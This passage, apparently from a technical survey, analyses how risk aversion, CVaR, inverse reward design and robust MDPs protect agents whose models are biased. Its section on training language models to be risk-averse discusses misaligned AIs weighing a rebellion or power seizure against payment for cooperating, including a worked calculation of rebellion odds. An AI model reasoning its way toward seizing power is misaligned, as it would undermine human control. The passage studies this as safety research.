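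Demski agreed that the threshold argument needs more assumptions, but he was reluctant to make assumptions about resources. He wanted to explore how far hypotheses learned from the same data must agree, though he suspected this wouldn't be quite enough. In another comment he considered an agent that is evenly split between wanting paperclips and wanting staples. The agent could make an object that serves as both, but if that is less efficient, it will make only one of the two and ignore the other possibility. Both men thought extra information can reduce the Goodhart problem, and Demski left open whether it can remove the problem entirely.

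Armstrong's third reply seems right but incomplete, because it depends on which candidates the agent considers. An agent will hedge if it knows that some losses are steep but is unsure which, but if all its candidates treat a dangerous loss as minor, it will not hedge against that loss, however it distributes its belief among them.

### A bound that tightens with the number of options

A February 2023 post on the forum LessWrong proposed a different fix for the optimizer's curse. The agent values each action at a lower confidence bound, a figure it believes the true value is very likely to exceed, and makes the bound stricter as it compares more actions. For 500,000 independent options, the post suggests a 99.9999% bound.

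The post's worked example contains an arithmetic error. Action A yields 1 for certain. For action B, the agent gives 99% probability to a hypothesis on which B yields 10,000,002, and 1% to one on which it loses a billion. The post gives B's average as 1.98, but it is about −99,998, so an agent that maximizes expected value would already reject B. With a gain of 10,101,012 instead, the average is about 1.88 and the example works as intended. The agent would then choose B, though adding a billionth to the probability of the bad hypothesis would reverse the choice. With any bound stricter than 99%, the agent would value B at minus a billion and choose A.

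The author also recommends looking for a cheap way to learn more before trying B. This is good advice, but it doesn't depend on using a lower bound. In the corrected example, an agent that maximizes expected value would pay up to 10 million for a test that revealed which hypothesis is true.

On the standard Bayesian view, the number of options shouldn't matter. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for online experiments. If the true values and the estimates come from the distribution that the agent assumes, and the agent selects based on the estimates, selection doesn't change its posterior (its belief after seeing the data). This is because selection multiplies the probability of every surviving combination of true value and estimate by the same constant, which cancels in the posterior.

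The result covers a company that tests many different product changes and launches the ones that do well, but not a company that tests one change repeatedly and judges it only by the tests it passed. An agent that keeps rewording a rejected action until a guardrail accepts it is in the second situation if the guardrail uses only the last score. A guardrail that kept all the scores could also update on the failures.

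When the posterior is correct, the tightening bound can make the agent too cautious. Take thirty actions with *m* = 0 and τ = σ = 1, and scale the post's bound down in proportion, to about 98.3%. The best corrected estimate averages 1.44, which is also the action's true average value. The bound subtracts 1.50, so the action's lower bound averages about −0.06. If a safe action is worth 0, the agent will typically choose it and give up an average gain of 1.44.

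That might be worth accepting in exchange for protection against a wrong posterior, but the bound protects the agent only in some cases. In the table above, A and B have equally noisy estimates, so the bound lowers both by the same amount and the agent still picks B. The bound also can't help an agent that never considered the true probability of disaster.

The bound does help an agent that has the right hypothesis but gives it little weight. Suppose the agent gives 3% probability to *p* = 2% and the rest to 0.1%. With ten independent options, the scaled bound is 95%, and the agent takes the novel action. With thirty, it is 98.3%, and the agent refuses. The agent has the same evidence about the novel action in both cases, so the change in its decision is hard to justify if its posterior is correct. If the posterior contains errors that vary between actions, a longer list is more likely to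 include an action with a bad error, and the extra caution makes some sense.

### Recent corrections for the winner's curse

Much of the recent statistical work comes from companies that run online experiments, which call the same problem the winner's curse. A company shows a new feature to a random group of users and launches it if the measured effect is large enough. Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, wanted a correction that would work better when the prior is wrong.

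Ordinary shrinkage uses one prior variance for every experiment, while their hybrid method adjusts the variance to each result. When the prior mean is zero, the hybrid method replaces τ² in the shrinkage formula with (*V*² + τ²)/4, so it shrinks large estimates proportionally less. If τ = σ = 1, the two methods compare as follows.

| Raw estimate | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
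| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

In simulations with a correct prior, ordinary shrinkage had no average bias after selection, and no other method could be expected to beat it. The researchers then made the prior wrong in several ways. When the true effects had a higher mean than the prior assumed, ordinary shrinkage got worse as the gap grew. When the true effects had heavy tails, it could do worse than no correction. The hybrid method beat the uncorrected estimates in both settings. In another test, where the simulated company selected on two measures but analyzed only one, the hybrid method had less bias than ordinary shrinkage but a larger mean squared error.

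They also used 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The average gap between the first estimate and the repeat was 1.280 thousandths without correction, 1.121 with ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 with the hybrid method, which is 21% smaller than without correction. In an earlier, shorter paper with the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) report that 90% intervals contained the result 91–92% of the time under all three methods.

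These are good results for noise, but repeating an experiment with the same measure would repeat any bias in that measure. The hybrid method also gives more weight to extreme estimates, which is sensible when they usually reflect large real effects. When an agent searches through thousands of unfamiliar actions, its extreme estimates may be mostly errors, and ordinary shrinkage would then be safer. The hybrid method reduces the biased estimate for action B from 1.6 to 0.75 and gives A 0.33, so the wrong action wins by more than before.

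The right correction also depends on what the agent wants to estimate. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish two versions of the curse. The selective curse is the winner's estimated value minus its true value, and the global curse is the winner's estimated value minus the true value of the best option. Regret is what the agent loses by not choosing the best option, and it always equals the selective curse minus the global curse. For example, if the winner's estimate is 12, its true value is 9 and the best option is worth 10, the selective curse is 3, the global curse is 2 and the regret is 1.

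They simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, running each setting 20,000 times. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias for both the selective and the global curse. This method chooses the winner with one half of the data and estimates its value with the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. When the treatments differed by 0.2 standard deviations, cross-fitting was best for the selective curse, but the bootstrap, which estimates the bias by resampling the data, was best for the global one. At 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate was best for both.

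The uncorrected estimate gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed. Berman and colleagues explain that regret depends only on which treatment the agent picks, so it is best to use all the data for picking. Correction often makes an estimate more variable, and a company may then be unable to tell whether a new treatment beats the one it already has.

The two treatments had equal numbers of participants and equal noise, so shrinking both toward a common mean could not have changed which one ranked higher. But the correction can change the choice when an agent has thousands of records of its routine action and fifty of a novel one.

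## Does risk aversion protect an agent whose model is wrong?

Risk aversion can compensate for a model that underestimates danger, because a risk-averse agent acts as if unlikely disasters were more probable than the model predicts, and this inflated probability may be close to the true one. How large an error it can correct depends on how risk-averse the agent is and on whether the model gives the disaster any probability at all. If the model also overestimates the danger of a safe alternative, risk aversion can make the agent's choice worse.

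### Conditional value at risk

CVaR, the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases, equals the expected value when α = 1. As α shrinks toward zero, it approaches the worst outcome that the model considers possible. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, define it for a cost *Z* as

CVaR_α(*Z*) = min over *w* of { *w* + E[max(*Z* − *w*, 0)] / α }.

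The minimum occurs when *w* is the value at risk (VaR), a cost that the agent exceeds with probability at most α. The second term then adds the average amount by which costs in the worst cases exceed the VaR. For payoffs, where more is better, the signs flip.

CVaR is popular partly because it is coherent. A coherent risk measure has four properties, which *Estimation of Expected Shortfall under Various Experimental Conditions* (2022) lists as monotonicity, homogeneity, sub-additivity and translation invariance. For losses, they mean the following:

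- Monotonicity: an option that loses at least as much in every case is at least as risky.
- Homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of 10 raises the risk by 10.
- Sub-additivity: two gambles together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR can violate subadditivity, because the VaR of two actions together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Take two independent actions, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. At α = 5%, each action has a VaR of zero, because it loses money less than 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of them loses is 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. An agent that checks the VaR of each action separately would see no risk in either. The CVaR is 80 for each action and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

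Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), warn that definitions which agree for smooth distributions can differ when a distribution has jumps, and that some of them then lose coherence. This matters for the choice between the routine and the novel action, where the only outcomes of the novel action are 2 and −100. If the model puts the probability of disaster at 0.1%, the worst 5% of cases consist of all the disasters and enough successes to make up the other 4.9 percentage points. Their average is

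(0.1 × (−100) + 4.9 × 2) / 5 = −0.04.

The shortcut of averaging every outcome at or below the fifth percentile would give the agent no risk aversion here. The fifth percentile is 2, which is also the best possible outcome, so the average includes every outcome and equals the expected value of 1.898.

### An adversary with a budget

CVaR has an equivalent definition, its dual form, which connects it to errors in the model. Suppose an adversary can multiply the model's probability for each outcome by anything from 0 to 1/α, as long as the new probabilities still sum to 1. CVaR is the worst expected value the adversary can produce. At α = 0.05, the adversary can multiply by up to 20, so it raises a 0.1% chance of disaster to 2% and lowers the total probability of success by the same amount.

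The dual form guarantees that an action's true expected value is at least its CVaR, provided no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as the model estimates. The true distribution is then one of the adversary's options. The agent doesn't need to know which estimates are wrong or in which direction. The guarantee holds for every action at once, so it applies to the chosen action however many the agent compares. If the model correctly predicts that the routine action always yields 1, that action's CVaR is 1, so an agent that picks the action with the highest CVaR will average at least 1.

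Most agents take many actions, so errors can occur at every step. Chow and colleagues prove that when an agent in an MDP minimizes the CVaR of its total cost, the adversary has a single budget for the whole trajectory (the sequence of states the agent passes through). The adversary may change the transition probabilities at each step, but the product of its multipliers along any trajectory can be at most 1/α. If the budget is 20 and the adversary multiplies one transition's probability by 4, it has a factor of 5 left for the rest of the trajectory.

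Chow and colleagues present this result as a reason to use CVaR against both chance and modeling errors. How well it protects against bias depends on how the errors combine. Suppose a disaster happens only if three safeguards fail in a row, and the model gives each failure a probability of 1%. The modeled probability of disaster is 0.0001%, and the adversary can multiply it by up to 20, to 0.002%. But the same model made all three estimates, so it may have underestimated all three. If each safeguard really fails 4% of the time, the true probability is 0.0064%. Each estimate is off by only a factor of four, but together the errors make the modeled probability 64 times too low, which exceeds the adversary's limit of 20.

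Applying CVaR separately at every step would easily cover this error, since it would raise the assumed probability of each failure to 20% and that of the disaster to 0.8%. Chow and colleagues consider that approach very conservative because it allows for the worst outcome at every step.

The single budget also makes the agent less cautious after bad luck. The agent tracks how much of the adversary's budget is left and adjusts α as it goes. If the agent started at α = 0.05 and the adversary spent a factor of 4 on a transition that then occurs, the agent continues at α = 0.20. This is consistent if the model is sound and the agent cares about its total cost. But if the model may be biased, a bad surprise is some evidence that the model underestimates danger, so the agent should probably become more cautious.

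### How much error a given α covers

In the two-action example, the true probability of disaster is 2%, which makes the novel action worth −0.04. A risk-averse agent refuses the novel action if the modeled probability divided by α is above the break-even point of 1/102, that is, if α is below 102 times the modeled probability.

| Modeled probability | Probability at α = 0.05 | Novel action's CVaR | Agent refuses if α is below |
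|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | −0.04 | 10.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.796 | 1.02% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 1.980 | 0.102% |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | no α is low enough |

In the first row, the agent scores the novel action at exactly its true value and correctly chooses the routine. The score is exact only because the model is wrong by a factor of 20 and α happens to be 1/20. In the second row, the model is wrong by a factor of 200. The agent is as risk-averse as before, but the novel action now scores 1.796 against 1 for the routine, so the agent takes it.

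The last row is the most serious, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. Other kinds of risk aversion have the same problem. An agent that treats a loss of 100 as 1,000 still multiplies it by a probability of zero. A model that estimates probabilities by counting will give zero to anything missing from its records. If a warehouse robot's model has no concept of a forklift, it leaves out forklift collisions entirely, so the robot can't give them more weight.

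Developers could respond by making α very small, but the agent would then refuse many good actions. At α = 0.05, it refuses any novel action with a modeled probability of disaster above 0.049%, and at α = 0.01 the threshold falls to about 0.01%. If the model is accurate and the true probability is 0.1%, the agent gives up an average of 0.898 each time it refuses. The agent can't tell from the modeled probability whether refusing protects it from a bias or turns down a good action.

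The developers need some idea of how wrong the model can be before they choose α. If they knew that it underestimated every disaster by a factor of 20, they could correct the estimates. CVaR is more useful when they know only a limit on the error. A limit is easier to justify for a disaster that has happened many times than for one that nobody has recorded.

### When risk aversion enlarges the error

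So far the model has been right about the routine action. Suppose instead that a faulty sensor has filled the robot's log with false reports of accidents during routine work. The model now estimates a 1% chance of the same disaster for the routine action and 0.01% for the novel one. The true chance for the routine action is still zero.

| | Routine action | Novel action | Gap in favor of novel |
|---|---|---|---|
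| True expected value | 1 | −0.04 | −1.04 |
| Modeled expected value | −0.01 | 1.990 | 2.00 |
| Modeled CVaR at α = 0.05 | −19.2 | 1.796 | 21.0 |

The agent chooses wrongly with or without risk aversion, but risk aversion gives it a much stronger preference for the wrong action. It would pay up to 21 to avoid the safe action, compared with 2 if it were risk-neutral. If a supervisor charged a fee of 5 for permission to do anything unusual, the fee would keep a risk-neutral agent to the routine but would not deter a risk-averse one.

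Risk aversion can also turn a right choice into a wrong one. Suppose the routine action has a payoff of 3 and false alarms put its risk at 0.5%. Its modeled expected value is 2.485, so an agent that maximizes expected value correctly picks it over the novel action. A risk-averse agent with α = 0.05 treats the false risk as 10% and scores the routine action at −7.3, so it wrongly picks the novel action.

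This happens because CVaR magnifies the differences between modeled risks, whether or not those differences are real. It helps when the model ranks the actions' risks correctly but underestimates them all, and does harm when the ranking is wrong. A wrong ranking is a realistic possibility, because the long record of routine work includes every false alarm.

The same concern applies to language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that score well, usually on a reward model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, RA-RLHF, which uses CVaR to concentrate training on the outputs with the lowest scores. The paper's own method trains one language model for many levels of risk aversion, so that users can change the level later without retraining. With either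 method, if a biased reward model gives the scores, training focuses on the outputs that receive low scores and gives no extra attention to a harmful answer with a high score.

### Risk estimated from samples

An agent also has to estimate its risk measure from data, and these estimates tend to be too optimistic. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, prove this for the entropic risk measure. For a loss *L* it is

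(1/*k*) × log E[e^(*kL*)],

where a larger *k* means more risk aversion. With a limited sample, the agent replaces the expectation with a sample average. That average is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, because the logarithm curves downward. For example, if the true expectation is 2 and the sample average is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the logarithms average 0.55, while the logarithm of 2 is 0.69.

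More risk aversion makes the problem worse. Sadana and colleagues consider an insurer whose lowest acceptable premium equals the entropic risk of a random loss. The loss averages 2.4, so a risk-neutral insurer should charge 2.4, while the most risk-averse insurer they consider should charge about 3.27. They estimated the premium from samples of 50 to 500 losses and repeated this 10,000 times. The more risk-averse insurers set their premiums significantly too low, even with 500 losses. Entropic risk depends on the average of an exponential of the loss, which gives most of the weight to the largest losses, and a sample can easily miss those.

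CVaR estimated from a sample is also too optimistic on average, for a reason that resembles the optimizer's curse. CVaR is defined as a minimum over *w*, and minimizing on a sample favors values of *w* that look good by chance.

An agent's risk estimates can be correct on average and still show no risk in most cases. Suppose a novel action has a 0.5% chance of disaster, so its true CVaR at α = 0.05 is −8.2, and the agent has 100 records of it. The records have a 61% chance of containing no disasters, in which case the estimated CVaR is 2 at every α. They have a 30% chance of containing exactly one, which gives an estimate of −18.4 at α = 0.05, and a 9% chance of containing more, which gives −38.8 or lower. These estimates average almost exactly −8.2.

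Sadana and colleagues note that the bootstrap still underestimates risk when the data contain too few extreme cases, because resampling can't produce a loss larger than any in the data. They instead fit a distribution to the data, with special attention to its tail, and use samples simulated from it to estimate the error in the risk estimate. These samples can include larger losses, and the method lowered the insurer's risk in their tests. But it infers what larger losses look like from the observed ones, so it couldn't reveal a possible loss of 100 if the data were a hundred payoffs of exactly 2.

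Searching over many actions makes the agent more likely to act on a gap in its data. Suppose it has 100 records of each of ten independent novel actions, all with a true disaster risk of 2%. The chance that any one action has no recorded disasters is 13%, but the chance that at least one of the ten has none is 76%. A risk-averse agent will take that action, since the action's estimated CVaR is 2 at every α.

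*Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall* (2014) describes an extreme version of this in finance. One asset may by chance beat all the others throughout a finite sample. An investor guided by CVaR would put unlimited amounts into that asset and bet against the rest, because doing so appears to offer unlimited profit at no risk. The paper shows that every coherent risk measure can create this illusion, and it attributes the problem to considering only losses rather than to coherence itself. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimator of a coherent measure is not necessarily coherent, and it constructs estimators that are.

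### Uncertainty about the reward

Caution can be more effective if the agent knows where its model is unreliable. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for a robot to work out where its reward function is unreliable. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to meet only dirt, grass and a target, so she writes a reward function for those three kinds of terrain. The robot later comes across lava. If it takes the reward function literally, it has no reason to avoid the lava and may drive straight through.

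Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot assumes that she chose a function that produces good behavior in the environment she had in mind. In symbols, the probability that she writes the function *w̃* when her true reward function is *w* is proportional to

exp(β × the true value, under *w*, of the behavior that *w̃* produces in training),

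where a higher β means a more competent designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backward from the written function to the possible true ones. Since the training environment had no lava, a function that punishes lava and one that rewards it would have led to the same behavior there. The written function therefore tells the robot nothing about lava, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as it was before.

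Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself keep the robot out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing expected reward over many reward functions is the same as maximizing their average. Suppose crossing the lava is equally likely to have a reward of 10 or −10, and the detour has a reward of −1. Crossing averages 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of reward functions from the robot's belief and choose the path with the best worst case, which is the detour. They call this risk-averse planning, but it is a form of pessimism, because it responds to the robot's ignorance about the reward rather than to chance.

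A different prior could also have kept the robot out. If the robot had believed that unfamiliar terrain was equally likely to be worth 10 or −100, the average would be −45, and even a robot that maximizes expected reward would take the detour. The worst-case rule is necessary here because, under the robot's actual prior, unknown terrain is no more likely to be terrible than wonderful.

Experiments on inverse reward design trained a simulated robot on a grid of 70% dirt and 30% grass, then moved it to one with 5% lava. The robot using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava sensor and received only raw measurements that differed between kinds of terrain. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target, so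 the robot could not detect that the terrain was unfamiliar.

The worst-case rule worked much better when it took the worst reward function separately at each step than when it took one for the whole path. Choosing at each step only requires that, for each dangerous terrain, some function in the sample rates it badly, while choosing once for the whole path requires a single function that rates them all badly. Either way, the robot won't avoid a danger that no sampled function rates badly.

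The choice of zero point can also change the decision. Suppose action A is worth 10 under one reward function and 3 under another, while action B is worth 4 under both. B has the better worst case. If values are instead measured relative to A, the differences between the actions stay the same, but A is worth 0 under both functions and B is worth −6 under the first and 1 under the second. A now has the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average behavior from training worked best. They suspect this was because their test grids resembled the training grid, and that the right choice depends on the situation.

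"Inverse Reward Design" notes that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold, and suggests that the robot ask the designer. The method works only if the true reward function, or something close to it, is among those the robot considers. The paper also assumes that the designer's mistakes follow a simple pattern, and leaves systematic mistakes for future work. The method therefore handles one important bias, the omission of something that never came up in training, but not the errors of a designer who consistently misjudges terrain she did think about.

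### Training language models to be risk-averse

Recent work tries to build risk aversion into language models for a different purpose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes it as a safeguard against misaligned AIs, which have goals their developers didn't intend. If an AI values each additional unit of money or computing power less than the last, it may prefer a small but likely payment for cooperating to a risky attempt to seize power. Forethought distinguishes this from risk-averse reinforcement learning, which concerns the return an AI receives in training rather than the resources it controls.

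Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) created the RiskAverseOOD benchmark in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* to test whether such training carries over to much higher stakes. They trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested them on gambles with astronomically large prizes. They aimed for a utility function of −e^(−0.01*x*) for a gain of *x* dollars, under which $40 for certain is better than an even chance of $100 or nothing. The table shows how often one language model, Qwen3-8B, chose the safe "cooperate" option at astronomical stakes.

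| Training method | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked answers) | about 70% |
| Tie training (the same, with some questions where options are equally good) | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimization (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Activation steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) | 39% |

These are big improvements, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' risk aversion isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even the best models took the risky option in nearly a third of cases.

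The benchmark provides little evidence about agents with biased risk models, because its questions give the probabilities of each gamble as numbers. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same questions and confirms this. The benchmark therefore tests an agent's attitude to known risks, not its ability to estimate unknown ones.

In one of the questions, option A has a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and an 86% chance of gaining $28,000. Option B has a 22% chance of losing $70,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. The target agent picks A, because at these stakes its utility function weights the loss so heavily that the gains hardly matter, and it chooses the option with the smaller chance of loss. A less risk-averse agent might make mistakes about the gains, but this agent's choice depends entirely on the two probability estimates. If it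 had to estimate the chances itself and put B's chance of loss at 13% instead of 22%, it would pick B.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to instill the same preference by giving four models a written description of a risk-averse character and training them to behave like that character. On two of the models, the best version chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time across four unfamiliar question formats, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the original questions. On the other two, the earlier methods did as well or better. One character-trained model became too cautious and rejected every favorable gamble in a test of close decisions.

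One of the new formats replaces the numbers with words such as "likely" and "unlikely". This is a little closer to real decisions, but the question still lists every possible outcome and indicates how probable each one is. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, is more relevant because it compares how 20 language models choose when a gamble's probabilities are explicit with how they choose when they have to infer them from experience. A similar comparison for models trained to be risk-averse would show whether they stay cautious when they have to estimate the probabilities themselves.

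Forethought suggests including both kinds of choice in training, and its proposal shows why accurate probability estimates matter. Suppose an AI believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. With the target utility function, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. But if the AI puts its chance of success at 52%, no payment is large enough, even if its true chance is 5%.

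## What does planning for the worst plausible model guarantee?

A robust planner picks the policy whose lowest expected value across its set of models is highest, a rule decision theorists call maximin. This guarantees a minimum expected value if the true model is in the set, but may guarantee nothing if it isn't. Robust planning differs from risk aversion, which gives extra weight to the bad outcomes of a single model.

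### The guarantee

Write *V*(π, *M*) for the expected value of policy π if model *M* is true, and *L*(π) for the lowest such value across the set. The planner picks the policy π* with the highest *L*. If the true model *T* is in the set, then for every other policy π

*V*(π*, *T*) ≥ *L*(π*) ≥ *L*(π).

The first inequality holds because *L*(π*) is a minimum over models that include *T*. The second holds because the planner chose the policy with the highest *L*. Searching over more policies doesn't weaken the guarantee, since *V*(π, *T*) ≥ *L*(π) holds for every policy at once.

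If *T* is outside the set, *L*(π*) is a minimum over other models, and the true value of π* could be far below it. The guarantee still holds if the set happens to contain a model in which π* does at least as badly as it does in *T*.

In the two-action example, the novel action is worth 2 − 102*p*, the routine action is worth 1, and the true *p* is 2%. If the set contains every *p* from 0 to 5%, the novel action's lowest value is −3.1, so the agent correctly declines it. If the set is a narrow range around the biased estimate, with *p* at most 0.1%, the lowest value is 1.898, so the agent accepts it. That guarantee fails because the true *p* is outside the set, and the action is actually worth −0.04.

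The planner is cautious only about which model is true. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that the planner is risk-neutral within each model, because it uses the expected value. If it knew that *p* was exactly 0.5%, it would take the novel action and accept a disaster in one of every 200 attempts on average.

### How biased data narrows the set

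Developers usually build a model set from data by including every model within some distance of their estimate. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, the policy has at least a 95% chance of achieving at least its guaranteed value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) includes this result as an exercise. This result assumes the data come from the environment in which the agent will act.

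Suppose the agent's records come from the dry place described earlier, where the novel action leads to disaster 0.1% of the time. The agent treats every *p* up to a standard 95% upper confidence limit as plausible.

| Records | Disasters | Highest *p* in the set | Novel action's lowest value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.95% | −1.01 | Routine |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.47% | 1.52 | Novel |
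| 10,000 | 10 | 0.17% | 1.83 | Novel |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.12% | 1.88 | Novel |

The agent makes the right choice only when it has the least data. With 100 records, it is so unsure that its set of plausible values still includes the true 2%. More records shrink the set around 0.1%, the correct figure for dry weather. The 95% confidence level also applies only to dry weather, so it guarantees nothing about the place where the agent will work.

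Using a separate set for each action can fail even when the data are unbiased. If the agent builds an independent 95% set for each of thirty novel actions, the chance that all thirty contain the truth can be as low as 21%. The agent will then tend to choose an action whose set wrongly excludes the danger, as in the optimizer's curse. To restore the guarantee, the developers need a joint set that has a 95% chance of containing the truth for all thirty actions at once, which requires a wider range for each action.

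### Robust Markov decision processes

Most agents make a sequence of decisions, so an error in the model can affect every step. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace robust planning for MDPs back to the 1970s. Early versions put simple linear limits on the transition probabilities, which made the problems slow to solve and the plans often far too cautious. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published the modern form, which uses statistical measures of distance to define the set of models and plans against that set efficiently.

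Ordinary planning in an MDP uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. The robust version adds a minimum:

*v*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *P* of Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ*v*(*s′*)].

Here *r* is the immediate reward and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. For each action, an imagined adversary picks the transition probabilities in the set that give the lowest value, and the agent picks the action for which this value is highest. To solve the equation, the planner starts with any guess for *v* and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls to less than a tenth of its initial size within 22 rounds.

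This works only if the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the probabilities for one state without affecting its options in any other. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. Grand-Clément proves this by showing that an algorithm that finds this worst case could also decide whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start, a problem known to be NP-hard.

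Whether the adversary sees the agent's action first also matters. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. If the adversary places the reward after seeing the agent's choice, the agent gets 0, but if the adversary must place it first, the agent can toss a coin and expect 0.5. Ou and Bi describe these as two kinds of rectangularity. An adversary that reacts can choose separately for every state and action, while one that commits first must choose for all the actions in a state together. The second kind generally leads to less cautious policies.

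Rectangularity affects learning too. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between the same two doors, and the reward is always behind the same one. After one try, it knows which door to use. In Grand-Clément's version of this problem, with γ = 0.9, an agent that remembers the result is guaranteed 4.29 in total, and one that keeps tossing a coin is guaranteed 2.37. But if the set also contains every probability between "always left" and "always right", the worst case is a reward that is equally likely to be behind either door, and memory no longer raises the guarantee. More generally, if a rectangular set includes all mixtures of its members and the adversary commits first, some policy that ignores the past has as high a guarantee as any other. A robust planner with such a set therefore has no incentive to find out whether its caution is necessary.

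### The worst at every step

A rectangular set allows the worst case in every state, even when those worst cases can't all occur together. For example, suppose a drone flies to a customer and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. The wind can slow the drone on only one of the two legs, but a rectangular set allows a headwind on both.

This assumption makes the worst case more pessimistic as the number of steps grows. Suppose a delivery robot passes ten junctions, each with an accident risk of 0.1%, or 1% if there is building work. A delivery has a reward of 5, and an accident has a reward of −100 and ends the trip. A rectangular set allows building work at all ten junctions, which gives a 9.6% chance of an accident and a value of −5.04, so the robot stays at home. If only one junction can have building work at a time, the worst case is a 1.9% chance of an accident and a value of 3.02.

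A "lightning does not strike twice" model set captures the second case by limiting how many times the probabilities may depart from the estimates. The planner therefore has to track how many departures have already happened. Grand-Clément notes that the method assumes the agent can observe the actual transition probabilities as it goes, but a real agent usually sees only which state it has reached. For example, a robot that has passed a junction safely doesn't know whether its risk there was 0.1% or 1%.

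Limiting the number of departures is sensible when errors have separate causes, but a biased model's errors often share a cause. If wet floors raise the risk to 1% at every junction, the delivery is worth −5.04, but the planner that allowed for one departure expects at least 3.02. The errors about the three safeguards in the previous section also shared a cause, since a single model underestimated all three failures. Rectangularity covers this kind of error, although it looks like an extravagant assumption.

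Planning with a rectangular set is closely related to applying a risk measure at every step. In 2012, Takayuki Osogami proved that minimizing certain coherent risk measures in this way is equivalent to solving a robust MDP. For CVaR, this follows from the adversary that can multiply the model's probabilities by up to 1/α. If that limit applies separately at each step, the adversary's possible choices form a rectangular set. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020), Bäuerle and Glauner study a game where nature responds to the agent's policy, and also find cases in which robust planning coincides with minimizing a coherent risk measure.

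An example from Rigter shows how much stricter CVaR is when applied at each step instead of once to the total cost. A process makes two random moves, each equally likely to go either way, so it has four equally likely endings. The two worst have total costs of 2 and 4. At α = 0.5, applying CVaR once averages the worst half of the endings and gives 3. Applying it at each step counts only the worse move both times and gives 4. Grand-Clément also describes how the value of the step-by-step version can depend on when the rewards arrive, even if the total has the same distribution.

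An agent can guard against both bad luck and errors in its model. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) considers a planner that minimizes the worst CVaR across a set of models. If the set allows each outcome to be up to *K* times as likely as estimated, this is the same as using CVaR on the estimated model with α divided by *K*. In a single decision with α = 5% and *K* = 10, the agent behaves as though α were 0.5%. Neither kind of caution helps with an outcome whose estimated probability is zero.

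### What a model set can contain

Two common ways to define a set are to include every distribution within a certain KL divergence of the estimate or every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance. KL divergence is another name for relative entropy. For an alternative distribution *Q* and an estimate *P*, it is

KL(*Q*, *P*) = Σ *Q*(outcome) × log[*Q*(outcome) / *P*(outcome)].

Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. The developers have to choose the distance between any two outcomes. Suppose they set the distance between success and disaster to 1. The table shows how large each kind of set must be to include the true 2%.

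| Estimated *p* | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| 0.001% | 0.132 | 0.020 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.020 |

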